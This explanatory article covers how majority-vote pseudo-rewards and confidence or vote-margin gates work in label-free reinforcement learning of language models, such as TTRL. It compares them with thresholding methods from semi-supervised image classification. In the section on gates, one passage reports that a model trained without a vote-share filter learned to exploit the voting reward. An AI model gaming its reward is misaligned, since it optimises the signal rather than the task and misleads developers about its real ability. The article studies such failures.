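# Confidence thresholds and vote-margin gates for pseudo-rewards in language model training

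## How majority-vote rewards work and what a gate changes

A confidence threshold or vote-margin gate is a rule that decides, during a language model's training, whether the model's own answers to a question agree strongly enough to count as feedback. Developers need such rules for reinforcement learning without answer keys, where the model answers each question many times and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Because the most common answer can be wrong, a gate withholds or reduces the reward when the vote is close or the model's confidence is low. Most experiments on gates use open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and math problems with short answers, so general claims about gates rest on fairly narrow evidence.

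### Training with an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model generates an output, some procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For mathematics problems, the procedure can be simple. The model writes a rollout, which is a complete response containing its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives the rollout 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because the program grades only the final answer, a rollout that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still gets 1.

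Automatic scoring takes almost no effort once an answer key exists, but somebody has to write the key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rewards that remain available when people stop supplying answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that each new question needs a new answer, and that in expert fields those answers are expensive.

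### Replacing the key with a vote

Suppose the questions are plentiful and the answers are missing. The model can still answer each question N times, and because it chooses its words partly by chance, the rollouts will differ. A program extracts the N final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, counts them, and takes the most frequent one, the majority answer. (The name is loose: 20 votes out of 64 are enough if no other answer has more.) Training then treats the majority answer as if it were the key:

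$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A pseudo-label, a term from image classification, is an answer treated as correct only because the model produced it. A pseudo-reward is the reward for agreeing with a pseudo-label.

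Majority voting assumes that correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes scatter over many. This assumption fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, and the procedure has no way to detect that. Yang and colleagues describe consensus as a replacement for the unavailable answer key that carries no independent guarantee of correctness. The vote also needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays, which would never match.

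### One training step in TTRL

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built the version that later work usually takes as its baseline. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the very questions that will later test it, without their answers. For a single question, one step runs as follows:

1. The current model answers the question 64 times. Zuo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, to 0.6 for most models and to 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models that already have long reasoning training.

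2. A program extracts the 64 final answers and counts them. The most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label.

3. Training keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts and drops the others. All 64 have voted by then, so the label benefits from the larger sample while the expensive part of the step, the update, handles half as much text.

4. Each of the 32 gets a pseudo-reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.

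5. The training algorithm turns the 32 rewards into signed weights and updates the model.

In a later pass, the updated model answers the question again and a new majority vote sets the pseudo-label, which may change if the model has improved. Zuo and colleagues ran 10 passes over MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 80 over the much smaller AIME 2024, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

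Other groups have kept the reward but changed the training around it. *TTVS* (2026) uses the same vote and 0-or-1 score. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the reward to new questions that the model writes itself, starting from 500 examples, and adds a rule that the shortest answer wins a tie.

### From rewards to advantages

The algorithm in the last step of TTRL is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training a mathematics model. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect and then compare each output with the prediction. GRPO drops that network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divides by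 the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

The result $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group (32 in TTRL), and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, the advantage is positive when the rollout scored above the group mean and negative when it scored below. The update raises or lowers the probability of the rollout's text in proportion to the advantage, and a clipping rule limits how much the model gains from a large change in a single step.

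If 24 of the 32 rollouts agree with the pseudo-label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each agreeing rollout then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each of the other eight gets about −1.73. The update therefore reinforces the majority answer and lowers the probability of every rollout that reached a different answer, including any correct rollout that the majority outvoted.

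If all 32 rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. When only a few rollouts give the winning answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives those few a large positive weight, which is one reason people worry about weak votes.

The majority-vote reward does not depend on GRPO. Zuo and colleagues also used it with two other algorithms to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and the learning curves were very similar.

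### What TTRL achieved

The headline result, from 2025, is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, its pass@1 (the probability that a single sampled answer is correct) rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, which is the 211 percent relative gain reported in the abstract. Its average over the four benchmarks in the main experiment (AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA) rose from 31.1 to 54.9.

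The starting point was low partly because this was a base model, one without the usual instruction training. Zuo and colleagues also report scores under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, which allow a comparison with the instruction-trained version of the same model. On MATH-500 the base model rose from 50.6 to 84.2, while the instruction-trained version scores 83.6, so TTRL did about as well there as ordinary post-training, without using any labels. On AIME 2024 the base model rose from 16.7 to 43.3, or from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 30, while the instruction-trained version scores 16.7. Zuo and colleagues concede that the comparison is not quite fair, since their model had practised on the test questions and the others had not.

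A model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, so the gains do not seem to come only from practice on the test questions. The initial vote did not limit accuracy either, since on AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the majority-vote accuracy before training. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model's learning curve was close to that of a model that received the true answers to the same questions.

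Training sometimes failed to help. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME fell from 0.8 percent to 0. Zuo and colleagues attribute such failures to missing prior knowledge, since voting can reinforce what a model already partly knows but has little to reinforce on questions far beyond the model's ability. Training on AIME otherwise worked surprisingly well given how often the majority is wrong on hard problems, partly because most wrong rollouts don't match the wrong label either and so still correctly receive a reward of 0.

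### Four questions

Benchmark averages don't show what happens to individual questions, so the table below gives four invented examples, each with 64 rollouts. Vote share is the fraction of rollouts that give the majority answer, and vote margin is that share minus the runner-up's share. "Scattered" votes are spread over many different answers, each with far fewer votes than the top two.

| | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Scattered | Majority answer is | Vote share | Vote margin |
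|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 48 | 8 | 8 | correct | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Q2 | 10 | 20 | 34 | wrong | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Q3 | 16 | 44 | 4 | wrong | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Q4 | 26 | 22 | 16 | correct | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The four questions illustrate a confident correct majority, a weak wrong one, a confident wrong one and a narrow correct one. They do not show how often each case occurs. An easy training set might consist almost entirely of questions like Q1, and a hard one might contain very few.

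Real votes vary this widely. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of 83 AMC problems. The votes ranged from near-unanimous to highly fragmented. On AIME 2024, the top answer's share can be even smaller than in Q2. Zuo and colleagues report that the most frequent answer received only 16.6 percent of their base model's predictions.

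Q4's result depends more on luck than the others do. If the model's true rates for the two answers were 26 in 64 and 22 in 64, a fresh set of 64 rollouts would put the wrong answer ahead about one time in four. In Q2 and Q3, the wrong answer's lead is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so sampling more rollouts would probably produce the same wrong label.

Plain majority voting treats all four alike. The leading answer becomes the pseudo-label, and matching rollouts get a reward of 1, whether the lead is 40 votes or 4. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loss of information, because the vote reduces a distribution of answers to a binary label. Q3 does the most direct damage, because training reinforces its 44 wrong rollouts and lowers the probability of the 16 correct ones.

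### What a gate adds

A gate uses some of the discarded information. Formally it is a function of the question's votes. Take the vote counts in descending order, $n_1 \ge n_2 \ge \dots$, and let

$$g(n_1, n_2, \dots) \in [0, 1]$$

be the strength at which training uses the question's pseudo-reward. Plain majority voting is the case where g always equals 1. A hard gate returns only 0 or 1, and a graded one returns values in between. When g is 0 no rollout for the question gets a positive reward, which is abstention. (Some gates also take in the model's uncertainty over individual words, and then g has further inputs.) The definition leaves open where in the update the strength g enters, and that choice matters, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel a factor that multiplies all the rewards of a question.

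*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard gate that makes the majority answer a positive label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and its vote margin exceeds 0.125. With 64 rollouts, that means at least 24 votes and a lead of at least 9. Otherwise the method gives no positive reward, though it may still penalise answers that are both rare and generated with unusually high uncertainty.

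Q1 passes this gate easily. Q2's top answer has a sufficient lead of 10 votes but only 20 votes, so it fails the share condition and the wrong answer gets no reinforcement. Q4's top answer meets the share condition with 26 votes but fails the margin condition because it leads by only 4. The gate discards a correct label here, which is reasonable because a different answer would have won in a fair number of resamples.

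Q3 passes, with 44 votes for the wrong answer and a lead of 28. Stricter thresholds are a poor remedy. A share threshold of 0.7 would separate Q3 from Q1, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the labels in Q3 were swapped, so that the correct answer had 44 votes and the wrong one 16, the counts would be the same, and any function of the counts would return the same value.

A gate can do more than filter out doubtful labels. Fang and colleagues keep a question only if its vote share lies between two bounds. The lower bound drops questions that are too hard for the model. The upper bound drops those on which the rollouts nearly all agree, because unanimous groups have zero advantage, and Fang and colleagues warn that training heavily on such questions can degrade the model. The vote share is the average majority-vote reward over a question's rollouts, so the filter runs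 after the vote and excludes rejected questions from the update. When they removed this filter, the model learned to exploit the voting reward, a failure known as reward hacking.

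## Confidence thresholds in semi-supervised learning

Gates for majority-vote rewards adapt a rule that researchers first developed for image classifiers in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger unlabelled set. A common test uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Researchers keep the labels of 4,000, 250 or only 40 images, hide the rest, and measure how well the trained model classifies new photographs. For each image, the model outputs a probability for every class, and researchers treat the highest as the model's confidence.

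Pseudo-labelling turns a model's predictions on unlabelled images into training targets. If the model's top class for a photograph is "frog", training proceeds as if a person had labelled it "frog". *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) cites a version from 1965, and the name became common after a 2013 paper by Dong-Hyun Lee. Later papers disagree about whether Lee's method had a confidence threshold. *FixMatch* describes it as keeping only labels above a preset confidence, while *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as training on every label.

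### Confirmation bias

A classifier that trains on its own predictions also trains on its own mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for a network fitting its own incorrect pseudo-labels. Training on a wrong prediction raises the model's confidence in it, which makes the label harder to correct later. They found that the network's certainty on images it misclassified rose sharply during training.

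Their naive version of pseudo-labelling used no threshold. With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it ended at 52.4 percent error, while a network trained on those labels alone reached 43.6 percent. The pseudo-labels seem to have done net harm, although the comparison is loose because the label-only network was also trained with extra image distortions and evaluated on a different set. With 4,000 labels, pseudo-labelling did better, with 11.4 percent error compared with 19.3 percent without it. Pseudo-labelling seems to need a model that is already fairly good.

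Arazo and colleagues addressed the problem with two remedies other than a threshold. One, mixup, trains on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The other guarantees at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, where a random batch would contain about one. In the 500-label test, the error fell to 32.1 percent with mixup alone, 35.1 percent with the labelled minimum alone, and 13.7 percent with both, so a steady supply of true labels accounted for much of the improvement.

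*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer. It also found that additional pseudo-labels help more if they are added early in training, when the model's own labels contain the most errors.

### FixMatch

FixMatch combined pseudo-labelling with a second idea, that a model should give the same answer for an image and for a distorted copy of it. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. The labelled images go through ordinary supervised training. For each unlabelled image the step runs as follows:

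1. A program makes a weakly altered copy, usually by flipping the image horizontally half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5 percent.

2. The model predicts class probabilities for the weak copy. The top class is the candidate pseudo-label.

3. If the top probability is at least 0.95, the pseudo-label stands. Otherwise the image contributes nothing in this step.

4. The program makes a strongly altered copy of the same image, with heavy changes to properties such as colour, contrast and rotation, and blanks out a patch.

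5. The model predicts the class of the strong copy, and the update moves that prediction toward the pseudo-label.

As a formula, the loss on the unlabelled images (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{b=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\max(q_b) \ge \tau]\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of unlabelled images in the step, $q_b$ is the prediction for the weak copy of image $u_b$, $\hat q_b$ is its top class, $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ is the strong copy, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $H$ is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the pseudo-label a low probability.

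The unlabelled loss is divided by $M$ even when few images pass the threshold. Early in training, most predictions fall short of 0.95, so this loss is small and the model learns mostly from the true labels. As the model becomes more confident, more images pass and the unlabelled loss contributes more. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the threshold therefore produces a natural curriculum, and they found no need for the hand-made schedules that earlier methods used to phase in the unlabelled loss.

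FixMatch reached about 5 percent error on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, and its strong distortions mattered more to this result than its confidence threshold. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave plain pseudo-labelling the same 0.95 threshold and got 46.5 percent error, against 4.9 percent for FixMatch in the same code, though the plain version also used fewer unlabelled images per step. When Sohn and colleagues kept the threshold but trained on weakly distorted copies instead of strongly distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then fell to 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes.

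They also varied the threshold itself, on a single choice of 250 labelled images:

| Threshold | Test error (%) | Wrong pseudo-labels among those that pass (%) | Unlabelled images that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 6.39 | 100.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.87 | 5.40 | 100.00 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 5.35 | 99.82 |
| 0.85 | 5.12 | 4.32 | 99.31 |
| 0.9 | 4.90 | 3.85 | 99.21 |
| 0.95 | 4.84 | 3.47 | 98.13 |
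| 0.97 | 5.00 | 2.30 | 96.35 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 2.06 | 92.14 |

Sohn and colleagues call the third column impurity and the last column the mask rate. They describe the mask rate as the number of images that the threshold removes, but their formula counts the images above the threshold, and only the formula fits the numbers.

A higher threshold gives cleaner but fewer pseudo-labels, and FixMatch concludes that their quality matters more than their quantity. The table supports this up to a threshold of 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to that level removes about a quarter of the test error, but beyond it the error rises slightly even as the labels keep getting cleaner. Test error differs by at most 0.28 points between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.99, while FixMatch's results with 250 labels had a standard deviation of 0.33 across different choices of labelled images, so the table can't reliably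 identify the best threshold. Both label columns describe the end of training, when the model is confident about nearly everything. They don't show how many images passed early in training, when a strict threshold is most limiting.

FixMatch used a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.95 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, when 10 percent of the images had labels.

### Thresholds that change during training

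A fixed threshold can discard many correct labels early in training, and it applies the same cutoff to easy and hard classes. Researchers have proposed several methods to fix one or both problems.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, look at the loss on the strong copy instead of the confidence on the weak one, and keep an image if its loss is below a limit that falls over time:

$$\rho_t = C\,\gamma^{-(t-1)}\,\hat\rho$$

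Here $\hat\rho$ is the model's average loss on the labelled images after a warm-up, $\gamma$ is 1.27 and $C$ is 1.0001. The limit shrinks every 9 passes over the data until it reaches a floor of 0.05. For a pseudo-label that names a single class, a loss of 1 means the model gives the label a probability of 0.37, and a loss of 0.05 means a probability of 0.95. So Dash starts permissive and ends about as strict as FixMatch. If the labelled loss started at 1, the limit would reach its floor after about 130 of the 1,024 passes.

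Xu and colleagues report that Dash selected more wrong labels than FixMatch at first but fewer after several passes over the data, while selecting more correct ones. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Dash had an error of 44.8 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for FixMatch. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the errors were 13.2 and 13.8 percent, a difference well within the noise.

*AdaMatch* (Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) sets the threshold at 0.9 times the model's average top probability on the labelled images in the batch, so the threshold moves with the model's current confidence. An average of 0.7 gives a threshold of 0.63, and an average of 0.99 gives about 0.89. Berthelot and colleagues designed the method partly for cases where the labelled and unlabelled images come from different sources, and they point out that a model's typical confidence varies from dataset to dataset. The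 rule never checks the model's predictions against the labels, but the model is learning those labels, so its confidence on the labelled images has some connection to the truth.

FlexMatch sets a separate threshold for each class. For class $c$, it counts the unlabelled images that the model assigns to $c$ with confidence above 0.95. A low count is a sign that the model has not yet learned the class well, so FlexMatch lowers the bar:

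$$\beta(c) = \frac{\text{count}(c)}{\max_{c'} \text{count}(c')}, \qquad \tau(c) = \frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)} \cdot 0.95$$

The best-learned class has $\beta = 1$ and keeps the full threshold. A class with half as many confident images has $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.32. At the start of training the model may assign most images to one arbitrary class, which makes the counts unreliable. FlexMatch therefore divides by the number of unused images instead of the largest class count while the number of unused images is larger. All thresholds then start near 0 and rise together.

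With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, FlexMatch cut FixMatch's error from 46.4 to 39.9 percent, and it matched FixMatch's final accuracy in under a fifth of the training time. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch, with 8.2 percent error against 3.8 with 40 labels, and 6.7 against 2.0 with 1,000. This is probably because the counts measure learning only if the classes are about equally common, and house-number digits are not. A rare digit then looks like a hard one and gets a lower threshold that it doesn't need.

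Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, remove the preset 0.95 as well. FreeMatch keeps a running average of the model's top probability over the unlabelled images and uses it as a global threshold, which starts at 1 divided by the number of classes. It also keeps a running average of the probability that the model gives to each class, and scales the global threshold down for classes whose average is low:

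$$\tau_t(c) = \frac{\tilde p_t(c)}{\max_{c'} \tilde p_t(c')} \cdot \tau_t$$

The argument for a rising threshold comes from a toy problem. Two classes occupy overlapping bell curves on a line, and the model's confidence increases with distance from the midpoint between them. How fast it increases depends on a parameter $\beta$ (a different quantity from FlexMatch's), which grows as training proceeds. A point $x$ clears the threshold $\tau$ when

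$$|x - \text{midpoint}| > \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With $\beta = 3$, a threshold of 0.95 admits every point more than 0.98 from the midpoint. With $\beta = 1$, the same threshold admits only points more than 2.94 away, and it would have to drop to about 0.73 to admit the points that 0.95 admits later, at $\beta = 3$. To keep the share of usable data steady, the threshold has to rise with the model's confidence.

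The toy problem leaves out the most worrying case, in which the model grows more confident in a wrong boundary. Its boundary is at the midpoint from the start. FreeMatch did improve on FlexMatch on real images, lowering error by 5.78 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with one label per class and by 1.28 points on ImageNet with 100 labels per class.

### Weights and margins

SoftMatch drops the cut-off. Chen and colleagues observe that any threshold is a weighting rule that gives each pseudo-label either full weight or none. They define the quantity of pseudo-labels as the average weight over the unlabelled images, and the quality as the weighted share that is correct. Moving a threshold normally improves one and worsens the other. In a toy problem with points in two interlocking crescents, only four of them labelled, FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71 percent of the correct pseudo-labels,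 and about 16 percent of the pseudo-labels that FlexMatch used were wrong. The example shows both failures clearly, but it is weak evidence of typical rates.

Their weight depends on how far the confidence $m$ falls below its running mean $\mu_t$, relative to the running variance $\sigma_t^2$:

$$\lambda(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge \mu_t \\ \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(m-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) & \text{if } m < \mu_t \end{cases}$$

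If the mean confidence is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, an image with confidence 0.8 gets a weight of 0.61 and one with confidence 0.7 gets 0.14, each multiplied by a constant that sets the maximum weight. As the model improves and its confidence varies less, the weight falls off more steeply.

The rules so far use the model's confidence at one moment or averages over many images. *MarginMatch* (Sosea and Caragea, 2023) also tracks each image over training. It takes the raw score of the predicted class, before conversion to probabilities, and subtracts the highest score of any other class. It then averages this difference, called the pseudo-margin, over training. An image whose predicted class keeps flipping between "cat" and "dog" gets a low average even if the model is confident about it in the current step.

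The average margin also needs a cut-off. To set it, the method assigns 5 percent of the unlabelled images to an extra class that does not exist, so their labels are wrong by construction, and takes the 95th percentile of these images' average margins. An ordinary image counts only if its average margin is above this cut-off and its current confidence passes FlexMatch's per-class threshold. With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, error fell from FlexMatch's 27.0 percent to 23.7 percent. On SVHN with 40 labels, error was 3.8 percent, so the extra check reversed the harm FlexMatch had done there by letting in more labels.

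### What does not carry over to language model rewards

Researchers have since tried both moving thresholds and graded weights on language model rewards. These techniques resemble the image methods, but several things that make the image methods work are missing for language models.

The most important difference is that semi-supervised learning has some true labels, while test-time reinforcement learning has none. Every FixMatch step includes 64 correctly labelled images, which correct the model when its pseudo-labels drift. Dash and AdaMatch also use the labelled images to set their thresholds. Unlike an image classifier trained from scratch, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training. This knowledge partly substitutes for labels, but it can't correct the model once training is under way.

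The image results suggest that a poor starting point can greatly reduce accuracy. When Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with one labelled image per class, accuracy ranged from 49 to 85 percent, depending largely on which images they drew. With the ten least typical images, accuracy was 10 percent, which is chance. All of these runs used the 0.95 threshold. TTRL's failures on graduate-level science questions look similar, and Zuo and colleagues attribute them to missing prior knowledge.

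Image classifiers also choose from a fixed list of classes that every image shares, so the number of images confidently labeled "frog" can inform the threshold for that class. Mathematics questions have open-ended answers, and the answer 42 to one question is unrelated to the answer 42 to another. The per-class rules of FlexMatch and FreeMatch therefore have no direct equivalent, and neither does distribution alignment, which adjusts predictions so that each class appears about as often as it should. Losing distribution alignment matters because adding it to FixMatch cut error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 50.0 to 40.1 percent, a larger improvement than any change of threshold in FixMatch's table achieved.

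FixMatch also differs from TTRL in using altered copies of its inputs. It takes the label from an easy version of the image and trains on a hard one, so a label with 99 percent confidence can still teach the model something. In TTRL, the rollouts that receive the reward are a subset of those that voted, and all of them answer the same question in the same wording, so little is left to learn when the vote is nearly unanimous. Under GRPO, a vote share of 0.95 gives each agreeing rollout an advantage of only about +0.23, while the few that disagree get about −4.4. A threshold that works for images would therefore select the questions on which reinforcement learning gains least. This is one reason to be careful about borrowing a threshold of 0.95. Yan and colleagues' gate sets a minimum vote share of 0.375.

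Confidence is also a different kind of quantity in a language model. A classifier computes the probability of every class in one pass. A language model's probability of giving a final answer is the sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it, so methods like TTRL estimate it from the vote. This takes far more computation, and the estimate is noisy. With 64 rollouts, a vote share of 0.95 means at least 61 matching answers. If a question's modal answer (the one the model would give most often if sampled without limit) has a true rate of 0.90, the question would pass this threshold about one time in ten. With a true rate of 0.97, it would fail about one time in eight. FixMatch's confidence has no such counting noise, although the random flips and shifts move it a little.

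In semi-supervised image classification, the unlabelled photographs stay the same throughout training. A wrong pseudo-label may change the model's prediction for a photograph of a frog, but the photograph still shows a frog in the next pass, and the loss still acts on the probability of every class. In reinforcement learning, the training data are rollouts generated by the model being trained. If an update reinforces a wrong answer, the next batch contains more rollouts with that answer and fewer with the right one, which raises the wrong answer's vote share, the number the gate checks. Once the right answer stops appearing among the samples, no reward can reinforce it.

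## Vote share, vote margin and other measures of confidence

Every gate compares a measure of confidence with a threshold. Researchers compute some measures by counting final answers and others from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words and word fragments) in each rollout. A model can be confident on a question by one measure but not by another.

### Measures that count votes

For one question, let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the fractions of rollouts that give each answer. The vote share and vote margin from earlier depend only on these fractions, and so does a third measure, answer entropy:

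$$\text{vote share} = p_1, \qquad \text{vote margin} = p_1 - p_2, \qquad \text{answer entropy} = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Answer entropy measures how widely the votes are spread over all the answers, so a low value means high confidence. With 64 rollouts, it ranges from 0 when they all agree to ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, when they all give different answers.

The table shows the three measures for the four invented questions from earlier. The entropies are calculated as if every scattered vote went to a different answer.

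| | Majority answer is | Vote share | Vote margin | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | correct | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Q2 | wrong | 0.31 | 0.16 | 2.86 |
| Q3 | wrong | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Q4 | correct | 0.41 | 0.06 | 1.77 |

Q4 ranks above Q2 by vote share but below it by vote margin. Q4's majority answer has more votes but a close runner-up. Q2's has twice as many votes as its nearest rival, although more than half of the rollouts gave neither of those two answers. Entropy gives a third ranking, in which Q3 is the most certain question, ahead of Q1. Q3 has only 4 scattered votes, and the 16 votes for its second answer keep its entropy lower than if they were scattered too, although they are also evidence of a serious rival.

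If the majority answer has vote share $p_1$, the margin is at least $2p_1 - 1$, because the runner-up can have at most the remaining votes. A share of 0.75 therefore guarantees a margin of at least 0.5. Yan and colleagues use thresholds of 0.375 for the share and 0.125 for the margin. With these thresholds, the margin condition matters only when the majority answer has 24 to 36 of the 64 votes, because with 37 or more the lead is always large enough.

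### Measures that use token probabilities

At each point in a rollout, the model gives a probability $\pi(v)$ to every token $v$ that could come next. For a rollout of $T$ tokens, the two common summaries are

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_t(o_t), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_{v} \pi_t(v) \ln \pi_t(v)\Big)$$

where $o_t$ is the token that the model wrote at position $t$. The first, $c$, is the mean token log-probability. The second, $\bar h$, is the token entropy averaged over the rollout. High confidence means a $c$ close to 0 or a low $\bar h$.

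Log-probability depends on the token the model picked, while entropy depends on all the tokens it could have picked. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats whichever it picks, but the log-probability is −0.11 for the first token and −2.30 for the second. When the model samples at temperature 1, the average log-probability of the token it picks equals minus the entropy, so over a long rollout the two measures give much the same information.

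*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses the mean log-probability to weight rollouts before choosing a pseudo-label. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the vote and uses negative token entropy as the whole reward. Yan and colleagues average the entropy over all rollouts that gave the same answer, then compare it with the average for the question to decide which rare answers to penalise.

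Token measures could in principle help with a question like Q3, where the vote counts don't show that the majority is wrong. Token-level confidence might be lower in the 44 rollouts with the majority answer than in the 16 with the correct one, but this would have to be tested.

### How well the measures separate right from wrong

Yan and colleagues report the average token entropy of correct and incorrect rollouts from Qwen2.5-3B before any test-time training. Minerva is a set of quantitative problems that draw heavily on physics.

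| Average token entropy (nats) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 0.208 | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.258 |
| Incorrect rollouts | 0.288 | 0.279 | 0.272 | 0.316 |
| All rollouts | 0.286 | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.303 |

Correct rollouts have lower average entropy than incorrect ones on all four benchmarks. Yan and colleagues call the gap substantial, but it ranges from 0.080 on AIME down to 0.027 on MATH-500. They give no measure of spread, so readers can't tell from the table how much the two groups overlap, and with a gap of 0.027 the overlap could be almost complete.

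The comparison also averages over rollouts from different questions. Most of the correct rollouts come from easy questions and most of the incorrect ones from hard questions. If the model is more fluent on easy questions, the table would show this pattern even if entropy never distinguished a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, separate how well a confidence score distinguishes between questions from how well it distinguishes correct from incorrect rollouts within a question. Their main statistic is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In their example, a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, nine rollouts are correct and all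 ten have a confidence of 1. On the second, one rollout is correct and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty rollouts but 0.5 within each question, because confidence differs only between the questions.

The test covered five reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with problems from AIME and GPQA and four token-level measures. Every measure on every model was better at identifying the questions that the model usually gets right than at identifying the correct rollouts for a given question. Within a question, entropy was near or below chance for three of the five models, and all four measures were close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B. On the smallest Gemma model, however, the measures worked fairly well for both purposes. The result may not transfer exactly to most gating experiments, because these are reasoning models and some are much larger than the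 models usually used there. It still weakens the case for using entropy to judge rival answers to the same question. Token measures do better at deciding whether to trust a question at all, because that is a comparison between questions.

Part of the problem is that confidence averaged over a whole rollout depends partly on factors that have little to do with correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that models have higher confidence on digits, mathematical symbols and formatting than on ordinary words, and on the later pieces of a split word than on its first piece. A rollout with more algebra and less prose can therefore have higher average confidence whether or not the algebra is right.

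The answer also takes up very little of the text. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA. The rollouts averaged about 600 tokens, and leaving out the answer token changed the average token entropy by only 0.0005 nats.

The answer token alone didn't help much either. Bahuguna measured how far the log-probability of the chosen letter exceeded that of the best alternative. Even in rollouts that disagreed with the majority, the median gap was at least 20 nats, and a gap of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1. By the time the model writes the letter, its reasoning has presumably settled the choice, right or wrong. Across all questions, a gap above 10 nats was 5.9 points more common among correct rollouts than incorrect ones. Within a question,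 the difference was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

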